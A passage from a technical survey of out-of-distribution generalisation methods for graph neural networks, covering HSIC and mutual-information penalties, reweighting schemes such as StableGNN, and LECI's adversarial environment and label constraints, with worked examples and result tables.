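The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) works by comparing pairs of graphs. If $z_c$ and $z_s$ are independent, two graphs with similar causal vectors are no more likely than any other two to have similar spurious vectors. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity, and the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

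which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. For two randomly drawn graphs with vectors $(c,s)$ and $(c',s')$, and kernels $k$ and $l$ for the two parts,

$$\text{HSIC} = \mathbb{E}[k(c,c')\,l(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(c,c')]\,\mathbb{E}[l(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\mathbb{E}_{c'}k(c,c')\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}l(s,s')\big]$$

With Gaussian kernels, this quantity is zero exactly when the two vectors are independent. The usual estimate from a batch of $n$ graphs is

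$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

- $K$ is an $n \times n$ matrix whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between the causal vectors of graphs $i$ and $j$.
- $L$ holds the same similarities for the spurious vectors.
- $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is the centring matrix, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. Multiplying $L$ by $H$ on both sides subtracts the average of each row and column, so that only above-average or below-average similarity counts.

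The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the product. This is the same as multiplying each entry of $K$ by the matching entry of $HLH$ and adding the results.

Suppose four graphs have causal values $z_c = (-2, -1, 1, 2)$ and spurious values $z_s = z_c^2 = (4, 1, 1, 4)$, so $z_c$ determines $z_s$. With the linear kernel $k(a,b) = ab$, the estimate equals the squared covariance. The centred spurious values are 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 1.5. Their products with $z_c$ are −3, 1.5, −1.5 and 3, which sum to zero, so the estimate is zero and does not detect the dependence.

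With Gaussian kernels of width $\sigma = 1$, the similarities between the causal values are

$$K \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.607 & 0.011 & 0.000\\ 0.607 & 1 & 0.135 & 0.011\\ 0.011 & 0.135 & 1 & 0.607\\ 0.000 & 0.011 & 0.607 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An entry of $HLH$ is about 0.494 if the two graphs have the same spurious value and about −0.494 if they do not. Multiplying each entry of $K$ by the matching entry of $HLH$ and adding the results gives 0.890, so the estimate is 0.890/9 = 0.099.

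A positive HSIC estimate from four graphs is weak evidence that $z_c$ and $z_s$ are dependent, because the estimator is biased upwards in small samples. Randomly re-pairing the same values of $z_c$ and $z_s$ gives 0.170 on average, more than the true pairing. With 25 copies of each graph, the true pairing gives 0.057 and random pairings average 0.003. Practitioners should therefore compare HSIC with its value after shuffling $z_s$ within the batch.

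### Orthogonality, correlation and bounds on mutual information

An orthogonality penalty squares the dot product of $z_c$ and $z_s$ within each graph. It takes very little computation but does not measure statistical dependence. If every graph has $z_c = (a, 0)$ and $z_s = (0, a)$, with $a$ varying across graphs, the vectors are always orthogonal, yet each one determines the other exactly. A correlation penalty sums the squared covariances between each dimension of $z_c$ and each dimension of $z_s$ across the batch. It detects the dependence in this case, but it misses nonlinear dependence, so it fails on the squared example.

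Mutual information covers every kind of dependence but is hard to compute for continuous vectors. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, use an upper bound called CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound) to separate lesions from imaging artefacts in skin photographs:

$$I(z_c; z_s) \le \mathbb{E}_{p(z_c,z_s)}[\ln q(z_c \mid z_s)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(z_c)p(z_s)}[\ln q(z_c \mid z_s)]$$

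Here $q$ is a small network that predicts $z_c$ from $z_s$. The first term scores $q$'s predictions on true pairs, and the second scores them on vectors from unrelated images. Training alternates between improving $q$ with the encoders fixed and changing the encoders to lower the bound.

The inequality can fail if $q$ is a poor model. In the squared example, the mutual information is one bit (0.69 nats). Both −2 and 2 have the spurious value 4, so the best prediction of $z_c$ from $z_s$ is always zero. A Gaussian $q$ with a fixed spread then gives a supposed bound of zero. A Gaussian whose spread varies with $z_s$ gives 0.28 nats, well below the true value. Predicting $z_s$ from $z_c$ would reveal the dependence, but a practitioner would not know in advance which direction works better.

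When Jia and colleagues removed the penalty on PAD-UFES-20, the benchmark where their method had its largest margin, the estimated bound rose from 0.08 to 0.38. Balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) fell from 70.0% to 64.0%, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. They used the standard data splits, so the experiment shows a benefit on uneven classes but doesn't test a planned distribution shift.

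Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GCIB*, bound a different quantity, the mutual information between the whole graph and the causal vector:

$$I(G; z_c) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z_c \mid G)}{q(z_c)}\right]$$

where $q(z_c)$ is a fixed Gaussian distribution. Lowering this bound compresses the causal vector but does not compare it with the spurious one.

| Penalty | Dependence it detects | Main cost |
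|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality within each graph | None reliably | One dot product per graph |
| Zero correlation | Linear only | One covariance matrix |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel | Any kind, given enough graphs | Two $n \times n$ matrices |
| CLUB | Whatever $q$ can model | A further network to train |

### Reweighting graphs

The penalties above change the encoders. Reweighting leaves the vectors alone and gives each training graph a weight, chosen so that features which usually occur together become independent in the weighted data. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Graph Neural Networks on Out-Of-Distribution Graphs*, introduce StableGNN, an earlier method from the two lead authors of DisC. It sorts the nodes of each graph into a small number of clusters, for example seven, and computes one vector per cluster. If $U^{(a)}$ holds the vectors of cluster $a$ for all $m$ graphs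 in a batch, the weights are

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\sum_{a<b}\widehat{\text{HSIC}}\big(w \odot U^{(a)},\, w \odot U^{(b)}\big), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i = m$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each graph's vector by its weight. StableGNN then trains the network on the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$ and alternates between the two steps. No cluster has a causal or spurious role; the hope is that the classifier will find the causal ones once they no longer occur together with the rest.

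The formula does not quite measure dependence in the weighted data. A graph with a weight of zero should be excluded, but the formula keeps it and moves all its vectors to the origin.

*OOD-GNN* (2021) avoids the large kernel matrices by using random Fourier features, which are cosines with random frequencies and offsets:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x + b), \qquad w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_{i<j}\big\lVert \widehat{C}_w\big(\phi(z_i), \phi(z_j)\big)\big\rVert_F^2$$

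Here $z_i$ is one dimension of the graph vector, $\widehat{C}_w$ is the weighted covariance matrix between the cosines of two dimensions, and the norm adds up its squared entries. A covariance between cosines can reveal non-linear dependence. In the squared example, $\cos(z_c)$ is −0.42, 0.54, 0.54 and −0.42, which has a correlation of −1 with $z_s$. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) had already combined these features with sample weights for images.

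Removing the dependence between every pair of dimensions can be harmful. Fan and colleagues point out that the nitrogen and oxygen in an NO2 group may be represented in different dimensions but belong together in both training and test data. *Learning to Reweight for Graph Neural Network* (2023) therefore groups dimensions by how stable their correlations are and removes dependence only between groups. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) adds that random Fourier features can scatter the information needed for classification across many dimensions.

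Fan and colleagues tested StableGNN on graphs whose label depends on whether they contain a house motif. They attached a star motif to up to 90% of the house graphs in training, compared with 25% at test. At 90%, StableGNN raised a GCN's accuracy from 69.68% to 76.35% and GraphSAGE's from 65.20% to 70.35%. Part of the gain may come from StableGNN grouping nodes into clusters, since the plain networks averaged all their nodes instead.

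A comparison on molecules separates the two effects. The table gives the AUC in per cent, except for MUTAG, where it gives accuracy. All four versions use clusters.

| Dataset | No independence objective | HSIC penalty on the vectors | Reweighting, every dimension | StableGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 76.47 | 75.76 | 75.32 | 77.63 |
| BACE | 79.65 | 79.04 | 78.71 | 80.73 |
| BBBP | 66.73 | 64.21 | 67.02 | 68.47 |
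| MUTAG | 80.13 | 80.92 | 79.17 | 82.13 |
| ClinTox | 87.56 | 90.44 | 88.89 | 90.96 |
| Tox21 | 68.63 | 68.87 | 69.05 | 69.14 |

The direct HSIC penalty helped on three datasets and hurt on the other three. StableGNN scored best on all six, but with four runs per method, its lead over the version without an independence objective never exceeded 1.3 standard errors. Fan and colleagues explain the difference between the two methods by saying that a penalty changes what the vectors mean, while StableGNN's weights change only how much each graph counts.

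Whether reweighting can work depends on the causal diagram. In the pooled motif-and-base data, weighting graphs whose motif and base agree by 0.66 and the rest by 2.11 makes the motif and base independent. But weights that depend only on the motif and base do not change how often each combination has each label. When the two disagree, the base still matches the label in 55% of cases, so the best classifier still follows the base. In the weighted data, the base matches the label in 76.4% of graphs and the motif in 71.1%.

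Under FIIF the base has no extra information about the label, so reweighting removes its predictive value. In the coloured digits of Fan and colleagues' later paper, for example, the colour would match the digit in only one weighted graph out of ten. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. At a bias of 0.95, the few graphs with unusual colours would carry most of the weight, and 10,000 graphs would have an effective sample size of about 600. *Learning to Reweight for Graph Neural Network* describes this loss of sample size as a weakness of earlier methods.

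### Independence does not show which part is causal

HSIC and mutual information are symmetric in $z_c$ and $z_s$, so a model that puts the base in $z_c$ and the motif in $z_s$ has the same penalty as the correct one. A constant $z_s$ is independent of everything, so it has no penalty even if $z_c$ represents the entire graph. Du and colleagues make the related objection that information-bottleneck methods, which keep whatever predicts the label and compress the rest, rely on statistical correlation and cannot determine whether it is causal.

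The correct split can also receive a higher penalty than a wrong one, because the true parts are independent across all graphs only under the covariate diagram. Sheth and colleagues divide methods for separating hidden factors into those that assume no causal links among the factors and those that allow them. A penalty computed over all graphs (a marginal penalty) suits the first group. In the pooled motif-and-base data, with the two forms of each part coded as +1 and −1, the correlation between motif and base is 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, but it is zero among graphs with the same label. A penalty computed separately within each label (a conditional penalty) is therefore zero for the correct split.

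Defenders of marginal penalties can reply that nobody uses them alone. Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, which deals with speech, text and video, combine four losses:

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{inv}} + \lambda_2\, I(z_c; z_s) + \lambda_3\,\lVert x - r(z_c, z_s)\rVert^2$$

The prediction loss uses $z_c$ alone, $R_{\text{inv}}$ penalises a relation between $z_c$ and the label that changes across environments, and the last term requires a decoder $r$ to rebuild the input $x$ from both vectors. Mai and Han argue that reconstruction rules out degenerate splits. It does prevent information from being lost from both vectors, but it still allows $z_c$ to contain the whole input while $z_s$ is constant. Reconstruction is then perfect, prediction is at its best and the mutual information is zero, so only the invariance term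 penalises this solution. Mai and Han often lack real environment labels, so they create virtual environments by adding different amounts of noise to the features. This noise does not reproduce a change like the one between environments A and B.

The theorem also assumes that the label is independent of the environment. This assumption holds in the motif-and-base example but not for assays with different proportions of active molecules.

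A penalty is more useful when some other loss has already fixed the content of $z_s$. In GOOD-Motif, the environment determines the base, so a branch trained to predict the environment will learn the base. DisC's loss for easy cues can also make a branch learn the base if the base is easier to learn than the motif. The next table covers the pooled motif-and-base data when $z_s$ contains exactly the base. The kernels are Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, and the cross-entropy is the lowest possible, in nats.

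| Content of $z_c$ | Prediction loss | HSIC, all graphs | HSIC within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 0.423 | 0.052 | 0 |
| Base | 0.377 | 0.187 | 0.036 |
| Both | 0.251 | 0.135 | 0.028 |
| Neither | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Prediction alone favours keeping both parts. If these are the only four options, a marginal penalty with a weight between about 2 and 5 makes the motif the best choice. Below that range $z_c$ still keeps the base, and above it $z_c$ drops the motif too. A conditional penalty makes the motif the best choice at any weight above about 6 in this calculation. Real encoders can also learn noisy mixtures, so their thresholds would be less sharp.

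Both penalties depend on $z_s$ containing the base. If $z_s$ contains the motif instead, a conditional penalty makes the base the best choice for $z_c$.

Conditioning on the label does not generally help under FIIF, except on benchmarks with one motif per class. Suppose either of two functional groups makes a molecule mutagenic, and each usually occurs with a different type of ring. Among mutagenic molecules, the functional group and the ring type are still dependent, so even the conditional penalty discourages the correct split.

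### HSIC compared with an adversary

HSIC penalties also appear in methods for classifying single nodes. *Advancing Edge Classification through High-Dimensional Causal Modeling of Node-Edge Interplay* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies edges, for example by whether one user of a site trusts another, and compares an HSIC penalty with adversarial training. Its method, CECF, treats the features of the two end nodes as a confounder that influences both the edge's features and its class. A second network learns to predict the edge features from the node vectors, while the node encoder learns to make those predictions inaccurate. In a variant of CECF, an HSIC penalty between the node vectors and the edge features replaces this adversary. LECI also uses adversaries, but they predict the environment and the label.

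The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for models built on a GCN, and training time in seconds. "No penalty" means CECF's architecture without the adversary. The first four tasks have two classes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Plain GCN | No penalty | Adversary | HSIC | Time, adversary | Time, HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-alpha | 79.8 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 79.7 | 25 | 15 |
| HSPPI | 50.0 | 53.1 | 57.7 | 50.0 | 286 | 3,208 |
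| Epinions | 75.6 | 71.2 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 376 | 646 |
| Reddit | 74.4 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 68.1 | 479 | 4,747 |
| Bitcoin-alpha, 4 classes | 51.4 | 50.2 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 25 | 20 |
| NID | 52.3 | 51.3 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 199 | 905 |
| MAG | 79.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 158 | 118 |

Feng and colleagues ran the same seven tasks with three types of GNN, for 21 comparisons. HSIC beat the adversary in only five and the plain GNN in only five, but it beat CECF's own architecture without a penalty in 12. Much of its deficit against the plain GNNs therefore comes from the changed architecture. HSIC was faster than the adversary on the smallest dataset but about ten times slower on HSPPI and Reddit, because its computation grows with the square of the batch size.

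The scores vary enough between experiments that they should be treated with caution. A separate test of the adversary's weight includes a weight of zero, which should be the same model as "no penalty". That setting scored 50.0% on Reddit and 57.4% on MAG, while the table lists 55.9% and 67.0% for "no penalty".

Feng and colleagues suggest that HSIC may miss complex non-linear dependence. This is doubtful, since they used a Gaussian kernel, which can detect any kind of dependence. Their adversary, by contrast, can miss some dependence because it minimises squared error and so responds only if the node vectors help predict the average edge features. Limited tuning is another possible explanation for HSIC's results, because they tried just three weights for it (0.1, 0.5 and 1).

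It is also unclear whether the adversary's gains come from independence. Feng and colleagues measured the linear correlation between node vectors and edge features using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables. The correlation was higher with CECF than with the plain GNN in six of eight cases, rising from 0.911 to 0.963 on NID with a GCN, for example. These tasks also have no known causal and spurious subgraphs, so they can show whether the penalties help training but not whether they help find the causal part.

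### Kernel width, batch size and penalty weight

The kernel width should match the typical distance between vectors, and the median distance in the batch is a common starting point. At $\sigma = 10$, the estimate for the four graphs in the squared example drops from 0.099 to 0.000006, because a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one. With a very narrow kernel, each graph is similar only to itself, and the estimate approaches $1/(n-1)$ whether or not the vectors are dependent.

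With a fixed kernel width, the encoder can lower the HSIC penalty without making the two representations more independent. If it shrinks every causal vector to a tenth of its length, the penalty on the correct motif-and-base split falls by a factor of 44, and the classifier can compensate with larger weights. Scaling the vectors to a standard size before computing HSIC prevents this.

Small batches create a similar incentive because they bias the estimate upward, and this bias grows with the spread of the vectors. For two independent, evenly split cues coded as +1 and −1, the estimate averages 0.006 in a batch of 32 and 0.0015 in a batch of 128. Training can lower the estimate by making the vectors less varied, even though the cues are already independent. Conditional penalties need even larger batches, since a batch of 32 with three labels leaves only about 11 graphs for each estimate. StableGNN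 used batches of 64 to 250.

A penalty weight from one paper rarely carries over to another, because raw HSIC depends on the kernel and the scale of the vectors. The weight of 0.5 that Feng and colleagues chose would be far too low for the motif-and-base example. Dividing HSIC by $\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(z_c,z_c)\,\text{HSIC}(z_s,z_s)}$ scales it to between 0 and 1, which makes weights easier to compare. Training without the penalty at first also helps, because the vectors then contain something to separate when the penalty is added. StableGNN does this for 20 epochs on synthetic graphs and 100 on molecules.

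Too strong a penalty drives the dependence close to zero but also lowers accuracy on both the training and test data. The drop can be abrupt. With CECF's adversary, balanced accuracy on MAG, which has ten classes, was 69.4% at a weight of 0.001, 18.0% at 0.01 and 10.1% at 0.1, which is chance level. On Reddit, the same weights gave 77.2%, 69.8% and 49.8%. A practitioner can tell this failure from successful separation by tracking the spread of $z_c$ and $z_s$ and the causal branch's training accuracy alongside the penalty. For reweighting methods, the corresponding warning sign is a sharp fall in the effective sample size.

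## Adversarial training against the environment and the label

In all three diagrams, the causal part is independent of the environment, but it is not always independent of the spurious part. Independence from the environment is therefore a safer condition to enforce if every graph has an environment label. LECI (label and environment causal independence), the method of Gui and colleagues, enforces it through adversarial training, in which one network learns to extract information from a subgraph while another learns to select subgraphs that lack that information.

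LECI has four components:

- The subgraph selector samples edges in the same way as GSAT. The sampled edges form $\hat G_c$ and the rest form $\hat G_s$.
- The predictor estimates the label from $\hat G_c$, with cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{pred}}$.
- The environment discriminator estimates the environment from $\hat G_c$, with cross-entropy loss $L_E$.
- The label discriminator estimates the label from $\hat G_s$, with cross-entropy loss $L_L$.

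A low $L_E$ suggests that some of the base has entered $\hat G_c$, and a low $L_L$ suggests that some of the motif has stayed in $\hat G_s$. Each discriminator minimises its own loss, while the selector minimises

$$L_{\text{pred}} - \lambda_E L_E - \lambda_L L_L$$

An edge mask doesn't remove node features, so LECI first passes features that shift between environments through a small network, which it trains against a separate environment discriminator.

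### From discriminator loss to mutual information

Let $q(E \mid \hat G_c)$ be the probability that the environment discriminator gives to the true environment. Its expected loss splits into two terms:

$$L_E = -\mathbb{E}[\ln q(E \mid \hat G_c)] = H(E \mid \hat G_c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(P(E \mid \hat G_c)\,\|\,q(E \mid \hat G_c)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from the true probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree. The best possible discriminator therefore has a loss of $H(E \mid \hat G_c)$, which gives

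$$I(E; \hat G_c) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat G_c) = H(E) - \min_q L_E$$

The selector cannot change $H(E)$, so it lowers the mutual information by raising the lowest loss that any discriminator could reach. The same argument gives $I(Y; \hat G_s) = H(Y) - \min L_L$. With optimal networks, and leaving out constants, the selector minimises

$$-I(Y;\hat G_c) + \lambda_E\, I(E;\hat G_c) + \lambda_L\, I(Y;\hat G_s)$$

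With three equally common environments, $H(E) = \ln 3 = 1.10$ nats. A discriminator loss of 0.40 shows that $\hat G_c$ carries at least 0.70 nats about the environment. A loss of 1.10 shows independence only if the discriminator is optimal, because a weak discriminator can have the same loss even when $\hat G_c$ contains the entire base.

### Gradient reversal and the delayed start

The selector and the discriminators need opposite updates from the same loss. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) with a gradient reversal layer. The layer leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass.

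If the gradient of $L_E$ with respect to an edge's weight is −0.5, ordinary training would raise the weight to lower the loss. With $\lambda_E = 10$, the selector instead receives a reversed gradient of +5 from this loss, which lowers the weight. The discriminator's parameters still receive the ordinary gradient, so the discriminator keeps improving.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes DANN, which uses gradient reversal to make a network's features uninformative about the environment. LECI applies the same mechanism to the choice of edges and adds the label discriminator.

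The reversed gradient approximates the gradient of the mutual information only when the discriminator is close to optimal. The strict version of LECI updates the selector only after both discriminators have converged, and repeats this cycle throughout training. Because this is slow, Gui and colleagues also describe a version that trains all the networks together. It starts with $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_L$ at zero and raises them gradually as the discriminators approach convergence. In their experiments, test accuracy began to climb quickly once the constraints took effect.

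### The lemmas and the two theorems

The guarantees rest on two lemmas:

- Under all three diagrams, a subgraph is independent of $E$ if and only if it lies within $G_c$. The environment constraint is therefore at its optimum exactly when $\hat G_c \subseteq G_c$.
- Under the covariate diagram, the label constraint is at its optimum exactly when $\hat G_s \subseteq G_s$.

The first theorem shows that, under the covariate diagram, $\hat G_c = G_c$ if and only if the environment and label constraints are both at their optimum. Neither constraint is enough alone, because an empty $\hat G_c$ satisfies the environment constraint and an empty $\hat G_s$ satisfies the label constraint.

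Under FIIF and PIIF, the true spurious part carries information about the label, so $I(Y;\hat G_s) = 0$ is the wrong target. Gui and colleagues replace it with a weaker property, which is that adding edges to $G_s$ can never reduce its information about the label:

$$G_s \subseteq G_p \;\Rightarrow\; I(G_s;Y) \le I(G_p;Y)$$

The second theorem covers all three diagrams and states that $\hat G_c = G_c$ if and only if the selector optimises the label constraint among the selectors that already satisfy the environment constraint. The environment constraint has to come first. Suppose for now that every piece of the base in the pooled motif-and-base data revealed the environment. The label constraint alone would put the whole graph in $\hat G_c$, leaving an empty $\hat G_s$ with zero bits about the label. The environment constraint prevents this by keeping the base in $\hat G_s$. The selector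 must then choose between a remainder with 0.46 bits about the label (base only) and one with 0.64 bits (base and motif). The label constraint favours the smaller value, so the selector correctly moves the motif into $\hat G_c$.

LECI adds the two constraints with finite weights. Gui and colleagues write that these weights reflect the environment constraint's precedence. On one synthetic dataset whose test graphs have new bases, they searched the environment weight $\lambda_E$ from 10 to 100 and the label weight $\lambda_L$ from 1 to 10. But for networks with a virtual node (an extra node joined to all others), which they used in their FIIF and PIIF tests, they generally searched $\lambda_E$ from 0.01 to 0.1 and $\lambda_L$ from 0.01 to 1. Those ranges allow the label constraint to have the larger weight.

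On their three-version motif dataset, LECI reached 83.20% under covariate shift, 77.73% under FIIF and 69.40% under PIIF. It beat ordinary training by 26 and 41 points in the first two cases but by only 7 under PIIF, which is about one standard error with three runs. Gui and colleagues suggest that the stronger link between base and label under PIIF weakens the gradients from the label constraint.

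Both theorems concern the training distribution. Gui and colleagues assume that, for the selector to recognise a motif attached to a new base, the neighbourhoods of the motif's edges must also occur in training. Each neighbourhood extends as many steps from the edge as the GNN has layers. With three layers, the neighbourhoods reach beyond a small motif such as a house and into the base, so an unfamiliar base can violate the assumption.

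### GOOD-Motif and the ablation

The ablation uses GOOD-Motif, a synthetic dataset that Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, created to test structural shifts. The motif that determines each graph's label is a house, a cycle or a crane. In the covariate version, each split has 18,000 training graphs and 3,000 test graphs:

- In the base split, the training graphs have wheel, tree or ladder bases. The validation graphs have star bases and the test graphs have path bases.
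- In the size split, motifs and bases match at random. The training graphs have bases from the three smallest of five size ranges, the validation graphs from the next range and the test graphs from the largest.

Gui and colleagues started with LECI's selector and predictor, then added the constraints separately and together. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

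| Constraints | Base split | Size split |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.38 (9.52) | 65.17 (6.48) |
| Environment only | 64.02 (21.30) | 38.69 (1.86) |
| Label only | 62.14 (9.37) | 53.57 (6.89) |
| Both | 84.56 (2.22) | 71.43 (1.96) |

On the base split, using both constraints raised accuracy by 26 points over using neither, a gain of more than four standard errors and far larger than either constraint gave alone. On the size split, the gain was 6 points, only about 1.6 standard errors. Using just one constraint lowered accuracy there, and the environment constraint alone brought it close to the 33% expected from guessing.

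The label-only scores are close to those of ordinary training (60.93% on the base split and 56.63% on the size split), as would be expected if the selector put nearly the whole graph in $\hat G_c$.

The environment constraint has the opposite weakness, since it does not penalize discarding part of the motif. In principle, the prediction loss should restore the missing edges. Gui and colleagues argue that it does so poorly because the selector samples whole edges, and the intermediate states the gradient must pass through have no clear meaning. The label discriminator helps by detecting motif edges left in $\hat G_s$. The environment-only runs varied widely on the base split, with a standard deviation of 21.30 points, so their average does not describe a typical run well.

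The size split may also contain information that the mask cannot remove. LECI keeps every node in $\hat G_c$ and changes only the edge weights, and on this split its GNN used a virtual node to capture global information. The environment discriminator may therefore detect the graph's size whichever edges the selector keeps. The constraint would then push the selector to remove useful edges without making $\hat G_c$ independent of the environment.

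On digits whose colours were new at test time, accuracy was 33.41% with neither constraint, 38.29% with the environment constraint and 33.64% with the label constraint. Here too, the best combination included a component that lowered accuracy on its own. The feature filter alone gave 19.33%, while the full method, which includes the filter, reached 51.80%.

### A base that does not reveal the environment

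The proof of the first lemma assumes that every part of the graph outside $G_c$ is associated with the environment. An arrow from $E$ to $G_s$ allows this association but does not guarantee it, and the assumption fails in the motif-and-base example.

The two labels are equally common in both environments. In A, the base matches the label in 95% of graphs, so tree bases make up 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50% of the data. In B, the base matches the label in 80% of graphs, and tree bases again make up 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 50%. The environment changes the relation between base and label but not how often each base occurs, so even an optimal discriminator with unlimited data cannot distinguish the environments from the base alone.

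The next table gives the exact values for four possible selections, in nats.

| Content of $\hat G_c$ | Prediction loss | $I(E;\hat G_c)$ | $I(Y;\hat G_s)$ | $I(E;\hat G_c \mid Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 0.423 | 0 | 0.316 | 0 |
| Base | 0.377 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.027 |
| Both | 0.251 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Neither | 0.693 | 0 | 0.442 | 0 |

The environment constraint rules out only selecting both parts, because motif and base agree more often in A (81.5% of graphs) than in B (71%). Of the remaining options, selecting the base best satisfies the label constraint, since it leaves the less informative motif in $\hat G_s$, and it also gives the lowest prediction loss. Following the second theorem's procedure exactly would therefore return the spurious part.

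The failure can also occur when the labels are imbalanced. If 70% of the graphs in each environment had the first label, the base would carry only 0.002 nats of information about the environment, which a discriminator could easily miss.

The concept-shift version of GOOD-Motif has a similar structure. Gui and colleagues paired houses with wheels, cycles with trees and cranes with ladders. These pairings hold in 99% of graphs in one training environment, 97% in another and 95% in the third. If the motifs are equally common and the mismatches are spread evenly, each base appears in a third of the graphs in every environment. LECI's experiments did not test this case because they used the covariate version, in which the base type or size differs between environments.

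Even the covariate version contains subgraphs that violate the lemma's assumption. A short chain of edges occurs in wheels, trees and ladders alike, so it carries little information about which base a graph has. This may be why Gui and colleagues found parts of ladders and paths harder to remove than parts of other bases.

### Conditioning on the label

Giving the environment discriminator the label as well supplies the missing information. The discriminator then estimates $P(E \mid \hat G_c, Y)$, and training minimises $I(E;\hat G_c \mid Y)$. Given the label, a matching base is slightly more likely to come from A than from B, and a mismatched base is four times as likely to come from B as from A. The best discriminator identifies the environment in 57.5% of cases from the base and label, but in 50% from the motif and label.

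As the last column of the table shows, the constraint now rules out the base, alone or with the motif, and the label constraint then selects the motif over an empty subgraph. In all three diagrams, $G_c$ and $Y$ are jointly independent of $E$, so the conditional constraint still permits the correct split.

The penalty needs a large weight because the signal is only 0.027 nats. Without the label constraint, $\lambda_E$ must exceed about 6 for the motif alone to score better than the motif and base together. With $\lambda_L = 1$, the threshold rises to about 18 because the label constraint rewards moving the base into $\hat G_c$.

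Conditional versions of DANN already exist for other kinds of data. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes C-DANN, which trains one environment classifier for each label and another on data reweighted to balance the labels. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) uses penalties to make the distribution of features within each class the same across environments.

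*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) shows that conditioning on the label is not always enough. In its counterexample, the stable feature $x_c$ determines the label, and the model observes $x_1 = x_c + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$, where the offset $\alpha$ depends on the environment. The distribution of $x_c$ also differs between the training environments and exactly cancels the change in $\alpha$, so $x_1$ has the same distribution within each class in both. A classifier using $x_1$ scores 100% in training but 62.5% in a new environment. The correct feature, $x_1 - x_2$, scores 100% in both but violates the conditional constraint.

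The motif-and-base example can fail in the same way. Suppose that 70% of graphs in A and 30% in B contain a house motif, and that the motif still matches the label in 85% of graphs. Among graphs with the first label, 93% contain a house in A and 71% do in B. Given the label, the motif carries 0.043 nats of information about the environment and the base carries 0.025, so the constraint penalises the motif more. It would be more suitable to test whether the environment helps predict the label once $\hat G_c$ is known.

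A conditional adversary can also fail when the stable feature's distribution does not change. Mahajan and colleagues tested this on data with a simple spurious feature and a more complicated stable one. Noise affected the spurious feature in 0% of examples in one training environment, 10% in the other and 100% at test. Test accuracy was 57.6% with ordinary training, 53.0% with DANN and 55.9% with its conditional version. They suggest that the model learns the simple feature first and keeps it because shifting its representation can satisfy the constraint. Matching examples with the same value of the stable feature across environments raised accuracy to 77.8%, but this requires knowing that value.

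### Signs of failed training

The environment discriminator's loss can reveal several problems, provided that a practitioner records it from the start of training.

| Behaviour of $L_E$ | Possible cause | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, then rises after $\lambda_E$ increases | Working constraint | Train a new discriminator with the selector frozen |
| Stays near $H(E)$ throughout | $\lambda_E$ or learning rate too high, or no environment signal | Set $\lambda_E$ to zero, then add the label as an input |
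| Stays low after $\lambda_E$ increases | Weak or vanishing reversed gradient | Raise $\lambda_E$ or smooth the environment labels |
| Swings widely | Overconfident discriminator | Smooth the labels or alternate the updates |
| Falls on training graphs only | Memorised environment labels | Compare with held-out graphs |

Gui and colleagues describe the loss's fall and later rise as the sign of valid training. On simple synthetic data the loss can climb back to the level of random guessing, while on real data it rises more gently. If it stays high throughout, the model can still be reasonably accurate, but LECI's constraint has no effect. They recommend measuring the lowest losses with both weights at zero, then searching around weights that keep the losses near those values.

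A flat loss is ambiguous because the balanced-base example produces one even with a perfect discriminator. Setting $\lambda_E$ to zero and training on the whole graph would lower the loss only from 0.693 to 0.685. Adding the label as an input would lower it to 0.666, so the environment labels do contain usable information.

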